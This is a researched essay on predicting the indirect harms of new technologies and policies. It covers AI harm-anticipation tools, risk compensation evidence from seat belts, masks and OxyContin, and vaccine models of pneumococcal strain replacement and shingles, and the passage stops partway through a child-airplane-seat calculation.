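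Tools that start from invented stories don't need a past case. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) gives the example of AHA!, a 2023 tool that used language models to write short stories about how an AI system might harm different people. In *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali developed this idea into a more structured exercise. They wrote 40 stories about how each of five types of bias in AI systems, such as training data that leaves out part of the population, might affect four groups in medical diagnosis and four in hiring. For each story they read, 251 students chose up to two harms from a fixed list, and a version of ChatGPT did the same. The researchers then arranged the answers in a table showing which groups might suffer which harms from each type of bias.

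A developer can use the table to decide which groups to consult about a particular bias. For example, 63% of those who read about a patient and a poorly chosen medical measurement picked worse health as a likely harm. But the exercise can't reveal many indirect harms, because every story begins with a biased system and people can only choose from the list. The researchers also left out broad effects on society because these are hard to trace to a particular decision by developers. Some answers were also doubtful, since a few students chose violence for stories that contained none.

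### Why opinions are a weak test

Researchers have tested these methods almost entirely by asking people whether a harm seems likely, new or relevant, or by asking users whether they feel better prepared. They have almost never checked whether the harm later happened. For years, researchers paid little attention even to whether such methods help at all. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) noted that few studies had tested the questionnaires that organisations use to consider an AI system's effects, although some governments already required them.

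Raters' opinions of how likely a harm is vary a great deal. In the test of *Farsight*, three raters used a four-point scale to score the likelihood that an email tool could leak information from other people's messages, and they gave it a 3, a 1 and a 2. Averaging scores from more raters would give a steadier result, but it would still measure only how likely the harm sounds to them.

Rating harms by plausibility is a particular problem for indirect harms, because the important ones often sound odd. If someone had suggested in 1995 that repealing helmet laws would lead fewer people to donate a kidney to a friend, most raters would probably have called it far-fetched. They would have given a high score to a rise in head injuries, which everyone expected. Scoring for novelty doesn't solve this, since a novel harm may never happen.

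Tests that use later data can have the same problem. Tang and colleagues trained their tool on products and incidents up to October 2024, then tested it on 150 products from the next twenty months. It beat the simpler search for 128 of them. The tool still worked on newer products, but GPT-4o again judged which past incident seemed more relevant. The test didn't measure whether any of the 150 products later caused the harm that the tool had warned about.

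Defenders of these methods can reply that they are only meant to provide breadth. Later steps never consider a harm that the list leaves out, while a false candidate takes only the time needed to reject it. On this view, it is unfair to criticise a futures wheel for containing harms that never happen. The argument is sound up to a point, and it fits how Fröhling and colleagues divide the work between agents and people. But a long list isn't necessarily broad, and breadth is useful only if the extra entries include real harms that a quicker method would have missed, which nobody has shown.

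A back-test could provide that evidence. Researchers could take thirty past measures, some with side effects that later studies measured and some where good studies looked for side effects and found none. They would randomly assign groups of people to make a futures wheel, hold a premortem, or spend an hour with a list of the five channels. Language models could do the same tasks if the researchers could stop them from using information about the outcomes in their training data. The researchers would then compare how many of the real harms each method found and how many hours people needed to check the candidate harms it produced. If the futures wheel found eight of twenty real harms and the list of channels found seven, most organisations should use the list because it is simpler.

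Researchers could also start a forward-looking test with existing lists of predictions. Fröhling and colleagues published theirs in February 2026, before anyone could know how most would turn out. Most of the predictions are too vague to score, so researchers would first have to make them more precise. For example, the agents predicted that the availability of professional mental health expertise would drop sharply. A testable version is that the number of newly qualified counsellors will fall by at least 10% within five years in countries where companion chatbots are most popular, compared with countries where few people use them.

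## Predicting how people will respond

Many of the harms suggested by groups and language models would happen only if people changed their behaviour once the system worked. Economists predict these changes by assuming that people respond to their own costs, risks and options. The analyst asks which of these will change for each group the system affects, and what that group will then find worth doing.

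Suppose a phone company introduces an AI system that blocks almost every fraudulent call.

| Who | What changes for them | What they may do next |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Answering an unknown number becomes safer | Answer more calls and question callers less |
| Fraudsters | Phone calls stop paying | Switch to text messages or knock on doors |
| Banks | They refund fewer victims | Employ fewer fraud investigators |

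The customers' response is risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a safety measure makes people safer or makes them feel safer. The fraudsters' response is substitution, which means switching to an alternative, as families do when flying becomes slower and they drive instead. These are the method's two standard predictions, but people may also give up an activity, as some American motorcyclists gave up riding under helmet laws.

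The method predicts which way people's behavior will change, but not by how much. The table would look the same whether customers questioned callers slightly less or stopped questioning them altogether.

### Using up the extra safety

The best-known argument for risk compensation comes from the economist Sam Peltzman. In the 1960s the United States began to require seat belts, padded dashboards and other safety features in new cars. Peltzman assumed that people weigh the benefits of fast or careless driving, such as saving time or having fun, against drawbacks that include danger. Safety features make such driving less dangerous, so drivers should do more of it.

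Suppose a feature would cut deaths from 100 to 80 if everyone drove as before, but people drive faster and 85 die. They have used up a quarter of the extra safety:

(85 − 80) ÷ (100 − 80) = 25%

If riskier driving offsets 100% of a safety feature's benefit, the feature saves nobody, and above 100% it kills more people than it saves. Vrolix (2006) points out in a review of the research, *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, that Peltzman's theory doesn't predict the percentage. Any figure above zero is consistent with the theory.

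The psychologist Gerald Wilde made the stronger claim, known as risk homeostasis, that people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour until they are back at it. If he is right, safety features make no lasting difference unless something also changes the target. Supporters cite Sweden's switch from driving on the left to the right in 1967. Deaths fell sharply while drivers were nervous, then returned to their earlier level within about a year. This suggests that people drive more carefully when they feel in danger, but not that they have a fixed target.

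Wilde's theory is hard to test because nobody can measure the target level of risk directly. In *Risk Compensation*, Masliah (2018) cites the researcher Rune Elvik's objection that the theory can explain any result. If accidents stay the same, the target did not change, and if they fall, it must have changed, so a forecaster who relied on the theory could never be shown to be wrong.

People also gain something when they take extra risks. David Henderson, in Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, recalls telling Peltzman at a seminar that people who drive faster benefit by saving time. A full account of a safety measure would include what people gain by trading away some of the safety.

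### Seat belts

In *The effects of automobile safety regulation* (1975), Peltzman used American data from 1947 to 1972. He used the years before the safety rules to estimate how many people would have died without them, then compared this estimate with actual deaths. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been 20% higher without the new safety features, but Peltzman concluded that the offsets to this benefit, including drivers' responses, were "virtually complete". The data suggested that fewer people died inside cars, while more pedestrians died and more crashes happened.

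Other economists soon got different answers. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving, but far too little to cancel the benefit of regulation. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with better data and found little or no offsetting. But Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down?*, thought the response was large, though their estimate was imprecise. Peltzman later called his own study "a primitive piece of work" in a *Chicago Booth Review* interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*. He still defends the theory and says the remaining argument is about the size of the effect.

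Laws that require people to wear seat belts provide a better test, because American states adopted them at different times. Seat belts can't protect pedestrians and cyclists, so if more of them die after a law takes effect, drivers have probably become less careful.

Early studies often found such a rise. After Britain's 1983 law, for example, casualties among car drivers fell by 23%, but deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists, according to research that Vrolix reviews. The research compared just one country before and after one law, and the researchers were cautious about the cause.

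Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, studied all 50 states and Washington, DC, from 1983 to 1997. They had figures for how many people wore seat belts, which most earlier researchers lacked. People are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, so comparing belt use with deaths can make seat belts seem to cause deaths. To avoid this problem, Cohen and Einav first estimated how much each law increased belt use. The increase was about 22 percentage points where police could stop a driver for not wearing a belt and 11 points where they could not. They then looked at how deaths changed with only the increase in belt use that came from the laws.

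Each extra percentage point of belt use saved about 136 lives a year. Deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists showed no statistically significant change. When Cohen and Einav repeated some earlier calculations without the two steps, the apparent harm to these groups reappeared, which suggests that it was an artefact of leaving those steps out.

But the benefit was smaller than the government expected. By the study's estimates, raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, compared with an official forecast of 5,536. Riskier driving could explain the gap. Another explanation is that cautious people, who have fewer crashes to survive, are more likely to obey seat-belt laws.

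Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis with data up to 2019. The stricter laws reduced deaths inside cars by 5% to 9%, and most of their estimates again showed no rise in deaths outside them. But when they gave populous states more weight, three of four versions showed more deaths among pedestrians and cyclists after a state moved from a weaker law to a stricter one.

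Even if those few estimates are right, drivers' responses have offset only a small part of the benefit. In Cohen and Einav's data, about 35,000 people a year died inside vehicles and 5,000 outside them. A 5% fall in deaths inside vehicles means 1,750 fewer deaths a year, while a 5% rise in deaths outside them means 250 more. The 5% fall already accounts for any drivers and passengers killed in extra crashes. Peltzman was probably right that some drivers respond, but he probably overestimated the effect.

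### Helmets, vaccines, masks and HIV drugs

There is little evidence that bicycle helmets lead to risk compensation, though they are a popular example of it. *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 23 studies. Eighteen found no sign that people who wear helmets ride more dangerously, three had mixed results, and the two that supported the idea came from the same laboratory. In many of the studies, people with helmets rode more safely, perhaps because careful people buy helmets.

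One experiment found a response that an analyst would miss by looking only at incentives and options. Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, told people that they were wearing an eye tracker, which was mounted on a bicycle helmet for some and a baseball cap for others. Those in helmets took more risks in a laboratory task, although the helmet couldn't make the task safer and nobody had told them it was for protection. Gamble and Walker suggest that the helmet made people think of safety without realizing it. This is a single laboratory result, and it fits poorly with the review's findings about real cyclists.

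The best-known fear about vaccines changing behaviour was that girls vaccinated against human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer, would have more sex. *Risk Compensation and Vaccination* (Brewer, Cuite and colleagues, 2007) has data on a vaccine against Lyme disease, which people catch from ticks, but none on HPV. The researchers interviewed 705 adults as the Lyme vaccine came out and again 18 months later. Vaccinated people cut back more than unvaccinated people on two of five precautions: using tick repellent and wearing light-coloured clothes. They still took these precautions at least as often as unvaccinated people did.

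Brewer and colleagues distinguish between unusually careful people who may relax to the normal level of caution and those who may become more reckless than everyone else. The second response would be a much greater danger to public health, but the study found only the first. However, just 42 of the 705 people had the vaccine, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect on the other precautions.

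For HPV, they argued that the feared response required too many steps. A girl would have to worry about cervical cancer, know that it comes from a virus spread by sex, let that worry govern her behaviour, and believe that the vaccine had removed the danger. Listing the steps is a good way to examine a predicted response, but it doesn't measure how people actually respond.

There is far more research on face coverings during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours*, Millest, Saeed and colleagues (2024) reviewed 47 papers and found no consistent evidence for or against risk compensation. In 10 of 13 laboratory experiments, people kept less distance from someone in a mask, but in five of six experiments in real public places, they kept the same distance or more. One laboratory study measured how far apart people normally stood,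 and its results suggest that people stood farther than usual from bare faces rather than closer than usual to masked ones.

Some evidence does point to compensation. *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Yan, Bayham and colleagues, 2021) used phone location data and found that Americans spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes a day at home after their state or county ordered them to wear masks. They also went more often to restaurants, where people take masks off to eat. Yan and colleagues could not tell whether infections rose or fell as a result. Officials may also have hoped that masks would let people go out again, in which case part of this response was what they wanted.

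The evidence is even more mixed for PrEP, drugs that people without HIV take to avoid catching it. The drugs don't protect against other sexually transmitted infections, so a fall in condom use could spread those. *Give PrEP a chance* (Rojas Castro, Delabre and Molina, 2019) describes a review of trials that found no sign of riskier sex, but people in trials also received counselling. Studies closer to everyday use suggest that some men used condoms less, perhaps mainly men who already had sex without them. In interviews with 41 people from one British trial, about half said they took more risks.

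Diagnoses of other sexually transmitted infections rose among people on PrEP, but clinics test these patients often and so find infections they would once have missed. Regular testing could reduce infections in the long run because people get treated sooner. Rojas Castro and colleagues, who want doctors to stop thinking in terms of risk compensation, stress that PrEP still prevents HIV. That is correct, and it answers the claim that the drugs fail at their main purpose, but PrEP could still cause indirect harm by increasing other infections.

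### When people compensate

Since the response varies so much, an analyst needs some way to tell when to expect it. Hedlund, an American specialist in road safety, proposed one in a lecture at a conference on injury prevention in New Delhi in 2000. He described risk compensation as the idea that people "use up" added safety through riskier actions. By his account, they are unlikely to do so if any of these conditions holds:

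- they don't readily notice the measure (visibility),
- it doesn't affect them physically or mentally (effect),
- they have no reason to change their behaviour (motivation), or
- someone else tightly controls what they do (control).

Anti-lock brakes meet none of the conditions under which drivers are unlikely to compensate by taking more risks. Drivers can feel the brakes working, trust them, save time by braking later, and are free to do so. An airbag, by contrast, is out of sight until a crash. Consistent with this difference, several studies in Vrolix's review found that drivers compensated more for devices that prevent crashes than for devices that only make crashes less harmful.

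The four conditions can rule out a response but can't confirm that one will happen. Seat belts are noticeable, make many people feel safer and leave drivers free to speed, yet drivers seem to change their behaviour only a little in response. The conditions are therefore most useful for shortening a long list of possible responses. "Motivation" and "effect" are also matters of judgement, so an analyst who already knows how a case turned out can easily interpret them to fit.

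A proposed product that hasn't been tested yet makes a fairer exercise. *Ethical Challenges and Opportunities Associated With the Ability to Perform Medical Screening* (2020) considers AI that looks for early signs of illness in what people type into a search engine. The search company could run it on everyone's searches without telling them, or offer it as a service that people sign up for.

| Condition | Quiet screening of all searches | A service people sign up for |
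|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Low until someone receives an alert | High |
| Effect | None on people who don't know about it | Users may feel that someone is watching over them |
| Motivation | No new reason to avoid the doctor | Skipping an appointment saves time and money |
| Control | Nobody makes people see a doctor | Nobody makes people see a doctor |

The quiet version should cause little compensation. With the other version, someone with a persistent cough may wait for an alert instead of booking an appointment. This would be dangerous even if the AI judged every relevant search correctly, because only about 16% of users searched for their symptoms before being diagnosed. The AI would have no relevant searches to judge for the rest, who might take the lack of an alert as good news.

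Keeping the screening secret would avoid the problem, but it would mean examining people's health without their consent. The paper instead suggests that the service warn users when it is likely to lack the searches it needs. An analyst could predict from this worry that people who sign up and receive no alert will wait longer to see a doctor about a new symptom than similar people without the service, and then test that prediction in a trial. The conditions don't help estimate how much longer they will wait.

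### OxyContin and heroin

OxyContin, an opioid painkiller made by Purdue Pharma, releases its drug over many hours. People who misused it crushed or dissolved the tablets, then snorted or injected the drug to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010, Purdue replaced the tablets with ones much harder to crush or dissolve.

The economist's questions are easy to apply here. The new tablets made OxyContin harder to misuse but did not treat addiction. A person who depended on it could avoid withdrawal by swallowing the new tablets whole, finding another brand of oxycodone or buying heroin. They could also seek treatment or stop.

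Coplan, Kale and colleagues, who all worked for Purdue, counted calls to American poison centres in the year before the change and in two years after it (*Changes in oxycodone and heroin exposures in the National Poison Data System*, 2013).

| Calls about abuse, per quarter | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OxyContin | 130 | 83 | −36% |
| Other products containing only oxycodone | 229 | 273 | +20% |
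| Heroin | 356 | 505 | +42% |

The new tablets seem to have done what Purdue wanted. Calls about abuse fell most for the strongest tablets, by 59%, which makes sense because people who misuse opioids prefer high doses. Accidental swallowing by toddlers fell by about half. A general decline in opioid abuse would not explain these drops, since calls about the other drugs rose.

It is harder to say how much of the rise in heroin calls came from people switching. There were 47 fewer calls a quarter about OxyContin and 149 more about heroin, so even if a heroin call had replaced every missing OxyContin call, two-thirds of the rise would have had another cause. Heroin calls were already growing by 3.4% a quarter before the change, and grew by 5.8% a quarter after it.

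If heroin calls had kept rising at the earlier rate of 3.4% a quarter, they would have grown by about 27% between the two periods, to roughly 450. The actual figure was 505, about 55 more, or about 35 to 75 more allowing for uncertainty in the earlier trend. OxyContin calls fell by 47, a similar number, as one would expect if many people had switched to heroin. But the match could be a coincidence, and a cheaper or more plentiful supply could also have made heroin calls rise faster.

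Coplan and colleagues cite a survey of people in treatment for opioid dependence that is consistent with a switch from OxyContin to heroin. The share who had recently used OxyContin to get high fell from 47% to 30%, while the share who had used heroin rose from 10% to 20%. The survey questioned different people each time, so it did not track whether individuals switched.

Abuse calls about other oxycodone products rose, but prescriptions for these products grew by about half over the same period, so abuse calls per prescription fell. Some of the new prescriptions, though, may have gone to people who wanted tablets they could still crush.

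Poison-centre calls are also only a stand-in for deaths, the harm that matters most. If the new tablets pushed people towards heroin, heroin deaths should have risen fastest in states where OxyContin misuse had been most common. National totals like Purdue's can't show whether they did, so a prediction about deaths should always name the places where the effect will be largest.

### What the regulator's advisers discussed

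The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked outside experts about the new tablets in May 2008 and again in September 2009. The summary minutes of the second meeting, the FDA's *Joint Meeting of the Anesthetic Life Support Drugs Advisory Committee* (2009), do not mention heroin or people switching to other drugs.

Several of the experts questioned whether the new tablets would reduce abuse much, and many were concerned about how little detail Purdue had provided. They also worried about strong doses reaching children and teenagers, and about Purdue overstating the improvement in its marketing. They still voted 14 to 4 in favour, with one abstention, and called for safety studies once the tablets were on sale.

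Most of these concerns were about the tablets not working well enough. The better the tablets work, the greater the danger that people will switch to heroin, so nobody would find that danger by looking for flaws in the product. But the minutes are only a summary. They list the names of sixteen members of the public who spoke, including several from groups that deal with drug abuse, but not what they said, so one of them may have raised the possibility of a switch to heroin.

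It would be unfair to blame the experts too much, because heroin seems an obvious answer in hindsight. But they could have asked "What will people who crush these tablets do next?" without knowing the outcome. Doctors who treated addiction could have answered that in 2009, just as trauma doctors could have answered a question about organ donors. The studies that the experts asked for also proved useful. Coplan and colleagues tracked heroin as well as OxyContin in one of the studies that the FDA required from Purdue.

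### "It will backfire" as a stock argument

People who dislike a measure for other reasons often predict that it will backfire. Rojas Castro and colleagues list earlier examples: the contraceptive pill, treatment for syphilis, clean needles for people who inject drugs, and the morning-after pill. Critics of each warned that making the behaviour safer would encourage it. Rojas Castro and colleagues think such warnings often express disapproval of the behaviour itself.

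False warnings can also do harm. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization warned that masks could create a false sense of security. *No evidence that mask-wearing in public places elicits risk compensation behavior*, a Dutch study from 2022, notes that such concerns may have delayed the use of masks. If they did, and if masks slowed infection, some people caught the virus because officials took an untested prediction seriously.

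This history is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't show whether a particular warning is right. Someone who rejected every warning of this kind would have been mostly right about seat belts and probably wrong about OxyContin. The motives of the person giving the warning don't show whether it is right either, since an opponent of a measure may have looked harder for its side effects than its supporters did.

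A better guide is whether people still want what the measure blocks. Peltzman said in his interview that a rule stops people from doing something but "doesn't take the basic incentive away". Few drivers wanted to drive more dangerously before they had seat belts, so the belts released little unmet demand. People addicted to OxyContin needed an opioid just as much after the new tablets arrived. For the phone company's AI system, this suggests worrying more about the fraudsters, who still want the money, than about careless customers.

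## Calculating the size of a harm before release

An economist can predict that blocked fraudsters will look for another way to steal, but not how much they will take. To estimate the size of a harm, analysts build a model, a set of equations for how things work now, and run it with the new product added. Vaccines are a good test of such models because modellers published figures before the vaccines were widely used, and health agencies then counted the illnesses.

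Two well-known predictions came from transmission models. These models divide a population into groups, such as people who could catch an infection and people who have it, and calculate how many people move between groups each day. One model predicted that a vaccine against some strains of a bacterium would let other strains spread, and they did. Another predicted that vaccinating children against chickenpox would cause a major epidemic of shingles, but none occurred.

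### Strains that the vaccine leaves out

Pneumococcus lives harmlessly in the noses and throats of many children but sometimes causes pneumonia or meningitis. In the late 1990s scientists knew of 90 strains, and the new vaccines covered only a few of the most dangerous. The strains seem to compete, perhaps for nutrients or for places to attach, so a child who carries one is less likely to pick up another.

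The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch put this competition into a transmission model in 1997 and explained it in *Bacterial Vaccines and Serotype Replacement* (1999). Suppose a vaccine works against strain 1 but not strain 2. Each day, strain 2 gains this many new carriers:

new carriers = λ × (N + c × A)

N is the number of children who carry neither strain, and A is the number who carry only strain 1. λ is the daily chance that a child with neither strain picks up strain 2, which rises as more children carry it. c describes the competition between the strains. If c is 1, the strains don't affect each other, and if c is 0, strain 1 keeps strain 2 out completely.

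Suppose c is 0.5, meaning that children who carry strain 1 are half as likely to acquire strain 2, and that 300 of the 1,000 children without strain 2 carry strain 1. Strain 2 then spreads as if 850 children were fully susceptible (700 + 0.5 × 300). A vaccine that eliminates strain 1 raises that number to 1,000, an 18% increase. The final increase in strain 2 can be larger because the new carriers also spread it.

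If only 20 of the 1,000 children had carried strain 1, the same vaccine would have given strain 2 just 1% more room. Lipsitch used this reasoning to explain why an earlier vaccine, against the bacterium Hib, had not led to a noticeable rise in related strains. Very few children had carried Hib before the vaccine. But he offered this explanation after the fact, and allowed that the two bacteria might also differ in other ways.

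Early trials of pneumococcal vaccines had already found the effect. In the Gambia, 79% of vaccinated children carried strains that the vaccine didn't cover, compared with 42.5% of other children. In South Africa the figures were 39% and 21%. Part of the difference could have come from how laboratories tested the samples. They usually identified only one or a few colonies of bacteria from each child, so a common strain covered by the vaccine could hide a rarer one that wasn't, and removing the common strain would make the rarer one easier to find. Lipsitch calculated how much of the rise this could explain. In both countries the actual rise was larger, although the Gambian study was so small that chance could account for the excess.

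The Gambian results came out in 1996, a year before the model, so the model partly explained something researchers already knew. More boldly, it predicted that other strains would spread further once most children had the vaccine, because unvaccinated people would also be exposed to those strains more often. A trial of 37,000 American children had found no increase in serious disease from other strains. Lipsitch warned that this might not last when whole communities were vaccinated.

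He was right to be cautious. *A mathematical model of serotype replacement in pneumococcal carriage following vaccination* (Bottomley, Roca and colleagues, 2013) reports strong evidence that the uncovered strains became more common in most vaccinated populations. They replaced the vaccine strains almost completely in children's noses and throats, but made up for only part of the resulting drop in serious disease, so the vaccines still prevented a great deal of it. The size of the effect also varied between countries. When Britain introduced the vaccine in 2006, planners expected the same results as in America, but other strains took over faster in Britain.

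Lipsitch's model couldn't have predicted the amount of disease, because it covered only who carried which strain. The harm also depends on how dangerous the replacement strains are. *Mathematical Modelling Long-Term Effects of Replacing Prevnar7 with Prevnar13* accounted for this in Britain's 2010 switch to a vaccine against 13 strains. The modellers didn't know how strongly the remaining strains competed, so they tried a range of values. Even with strong competition, the other strains were unlikely to cancel the vaccine's benefit, mainly because they cause less serious disease in people over 65, who have most of the cases. That worst case was enough to decide whether to use the vaccine.

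### The predicted shingles epidemic

After a child recovers from chickenpox, the virus stays dormant in the nerves. Decades later it can reactivate and cause shingles, a painful rash. According to Adams, in *England is set to introduce a varicella vaccine. Why now?*, this happens to 15–25% of people. In 1965 R. E. Hope-Simpson suggested that contact with children who have chickenpox boosts adults' immunity, which keeps the dormant virus in check. If so, vaccinating children would remove these boosts, and shingles would become more common until vaccinated generations, who are less prone to it, replaced the older ones.

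Brisson, Gay and colleagues (2002), in *Exposure to varicella boosts immunity to herpes-zoster*, tried to calculate the effect. They found that adults who lived with children had 25% less shingles than adults who didn't (plausible range 11% to 37%). In the version of their model that best fitted the data, a boost to immunity lasted 20 years on average (plausible range 7 to 41 years). The model predicted a major shingles epidemic that would affect more than half of people aged 10 to 44 when vaccination began.

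The length of a boost has a large effect on the answer, and shingles records from before vaccination reveal little about it. A simplified model with invented numbers shows why. Suppose adults meet a child with chickenpox once every ten years on average. Each meeting protects them completely from shingles for an average of D years. The share of adults without protection at any time is then

(1/D) ÷ (1/D + 1/10)

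| | Boost lasts 2 years | Boost lasts 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Share of adults unprotected before vaccination | 83% | 33% |
| Yearly shingles cases per 1,000 adults before vaccination | 3 | 3 |
| Yearly risk per 1,000 unprotected adults needed to produce those cases | 3.6 | 9 |
| Yearly cases per 1,000 adults after chickenpox disappears and all boosts wear off | 3.6 | 9 |

Both versions fit the old records perfectly, but one predicts that shingles will rise by 20% and the other that it will triple. *Herpes Zoster Risk Reduction through Exposure to Chickenpox Patients* (Ogunjimi, Van Damme and Beutels, 2013), a review of the research, noted that no published modelling study had compared how well the data fitted with and without boosting.

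Brisson and colleagues got some extra evidence by comparing adults with and without children at home, but it was indirect. Parents may differ from other adults in ways that affect their risk of shingles, such as their general health. Everyone in the comparison also lived in a country where chickenpox was common, so nobody had gone decades without any chance of a boost to their immunity.

### What happened to shingles in the United States

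The United States began vaccinating children against chickenpox in 1995, and at first the prediction seemed to be coming true. A telephone survey in Massachusetts found that chickenpox fell by 79% between 1998 and 2003, while shingles rose by 90% between 1999 and 2003. *The incidence of varicella and herpes zoster in Massachusetts*, which reported the survey, described vaccination as only one of several possible explanations for the rise in shingles.

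Longer records made it look less likely that chickenpox vaccination increases shingles. *Increasing incidence associated with herpes zoster infection in British Columbia, Canada* cites a study of Americans over 65, whose rate of shingles rose by 39% between 1992 and 2010. The rise started before vaccination was widespread, and according to the review *Impact of varicella vaccination on the epidemiology of herpes zoster*, shingles also became more common in countries that didn't routinely vaccinate against chickenpox. The rise is therefore weak evidence for the models that assumed exposure to chickenpox boosts immunity to shingles for 20 years, even though they had predicted an increase of about 15% to 40% ten years after vaccination began.

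*The Impact of Universal Varicella Vaccination on Herpes Zoster Incidence* (Leung, Dooling and colleagues, 2022) tracks shingles through insurance claims from 1998 to 2019. Shingles rose at first in every age group over 30, then declined, beginning with the oldest. In younger age groups, it declined once everyone in the group had been born after the vaccine arrived. The researchers, most of whom worked for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, concluded that the American data do not support the predicted rise in adults.

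An earlier study led by Leung, which Ogunjimi and colleagues describe, found evidence for both sides. Shingles was no more common in states with high vaccination rates than in states with low ones, although it should have been if vaccination were driving the increase. But adults aged 20 to 50 who lived with children used to have less shingles than other adults. This advantage shrank as vaccination spread and was gone by 2005, as would be expected if children with chickenpox had been boosting their parents' immunity.

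British medical records also suggest that exposure to chickenpox boosts adults' immunity to shingles. *Risk of herpes zoster after exposure to varicella* (Forbes, Douglas and colleagues, 2020) examined 9,604 adults who had developed shingles and had lived with a child who had chickenpox. It compared different periods in the same person's life, which removes fixed differences between parents and other adults. Shingles was 33% less likely in the two years after the child's illness and 27% less likely 10 to 20 years later. This protection was partial, whereas the earlier policy models had assumed complete protection while a boost lasted.

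These results are hard to combine into a single number. The protection that Forbes and colleagues found was partial but lasted for many years, while studies of immune responses suggest that a boost fades within about two. Even models that agree on how long a boost lasts can disagree about its effects. *Integrating between-host transmission and within-host immunity* (Ogunjimi et al.) modelled individual people's immunity and estimated that boosts last one or two years, but still predicted that shingles would peak at 75% above its old rate, 31 years after vaccination began. *The impact of childhood varicella vaccination on the incidence of herpes zoster* (Sauboin, Holl and colleagues, 2019) used a model with the same basic structure as Brisson's and predicted a peak rise of 1.3% if boosts last two years and 5.7% if they last 20. Half of Sauboin's team worked for GSK, which makes a chickenpox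 vaccine, but the gap between 1.3% and 75% mostly shows how much results depend on a model's other assumptions.

The forecast of a major shingles epidemic was a false alarm. Exposure to chickenpox does seem to give some protection against shingles, so the modellers were right that less exposure could lead to more cases, but they greatly overestimated the effect. A small increase could still be hidden in the general rise in shingles. If the 31-year estimate is right, the American peak would come around 2026, although the decline among adults makes a large peak unlikely.

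### Sixteen years of delay in Britain

In October 2009 the Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation (JCVI), which advises the British government on vaccines, decided against routine chickenpox vaccination. Its modelling suggested that a programme might take 80 to 100 years to become good value for money. The *JCVI statement on a childhood varicella (chickenpox) vaccination programme* (2023) gives the predicted rise in shingles among middle-aged adults as the main reason. Forbes and colleagues counted 17 European countries without routine chickenpox vaccination in 2020 and gave fear of more shingles as one reason.

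The committee changed its mind in 2023. Its modellers had fitted a new model to the American records and cut the assumed length of a boost from 20 years to about three, while also testing one year and five years. Vaccination now looked like good value. The new model's agreement with the American data doesn't independently confirm it, because the modellers used those data to build it.

Just over sixteen years after the committee's first decision, England started routine vaccination on 1 January 2026, as the official letter *Introduction of a routine varicella (MMRV) vaccination programme for children* (2025) had announced. Shingles wasn't the only reason for the wait. Hazell (2025), a doctor writing for the Royal College of General Practitioners' learning service, says that hospitals had often recorded a complication such as pneumonia but not the chickenpox that caused it, so the committee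 had probably underestimated the cost of the disease. A combined vaccine also saved a separate appointment, and older adults could by then get a shingles vaccine.

Chickenpox kills around 20 people a year in Britain, according to Hazell, which is about 320 over sixteen years. A vaccination programme that began in 2009 would have prevented only some of those deaths, because it takes time to reduce infection among people too old or too young for the vaccine. It would also have spared many children a week of illness.

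### Why one model did better

Neither modeller had good measurements of how strains compete. Lipsitch wrote that scientists knew little about it, and that the vaccine trials were perhaps the best evidence that strains compete at all. But researchers in those trials had given a few hundred children roughly what the vaccine programme would give millions, and had counted the strains that replaced the ones the vaccine targeted.

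Nobody had done the equivalent for shingles. The closest version would have been to keep a group of adults away from chickenpox for twenty years and compare their rate of shingles with everyone else's. A study published nine years after Brisson's forecast compared the general population with members of monastic orders, chosen because they had been exposed to chickenpox less often. It found no more shingles among the members of the orders, but its methods had problems.

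Readers of a forecast of an indirect harm can start by asking where each input came from. Someone may have measured it directly, inferred it from a comparison between different people, or chosen it because it made the model fit. An input chosen for fit deserves the most suspicion. Readers can then rerun the model with the lowest and highest plausible values of the weakest input. If the predicted harm ranges from a 20% rise to a tripling, the model hasn't really predicted its size, however precise the central figure looks.

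Two cases can't establish a general rule, and the comparison slightly favors Lipsitch because he already had the Gambian results. Still, the range of 7 to 41 years for the key input was a visible warning in 2002.

### How many families would have to drive?

Sometimes the weakest input is the share of people who will respond in a harmful way. An analyst who can't predict that share can calculate the break-even share instead, which is the share at which the indirect harm would exactly cancel the benefit:

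break-even share = benefit ÷ harm if everyone responded

It is usually easier to judge whether the real share is above or below some figure than to say exactly what it is.

The best-known example is a rule that safety campaigners wanted in the United States, requiring every child on a plane to have a seat with a proper restraint. Children under two can fly free on a parent's lap, but they are more likely to die there in a crash that other passengers survive. Under the rule, their parents would have to buy another ticket, and some might drive instead, which is more dangerous for most journeys that people make by air.

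Newman, Johnston and Grossman (2003) calculated the break-even share in *Effects and Costs of Requiring Child-Restraint Systems for Young Children*. Their inputs give the following sums, where one "boarding" means one child getting on one plane.

| Quantity | Calculation | Deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Children's lives saved by the seats | 6.5 million boardings × 27.7 deaths per 100 million × 0.3 × 0.75 | 0.405 |
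| Road deaths if every family drove | 6.5 million × 300 miles × 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles × 1.5 × 0.294 | 12.9 |
| Air deaths avoided if every family drove | 6.5 million × 3 people × 27.7 deaths per 100 million | 5.4 |

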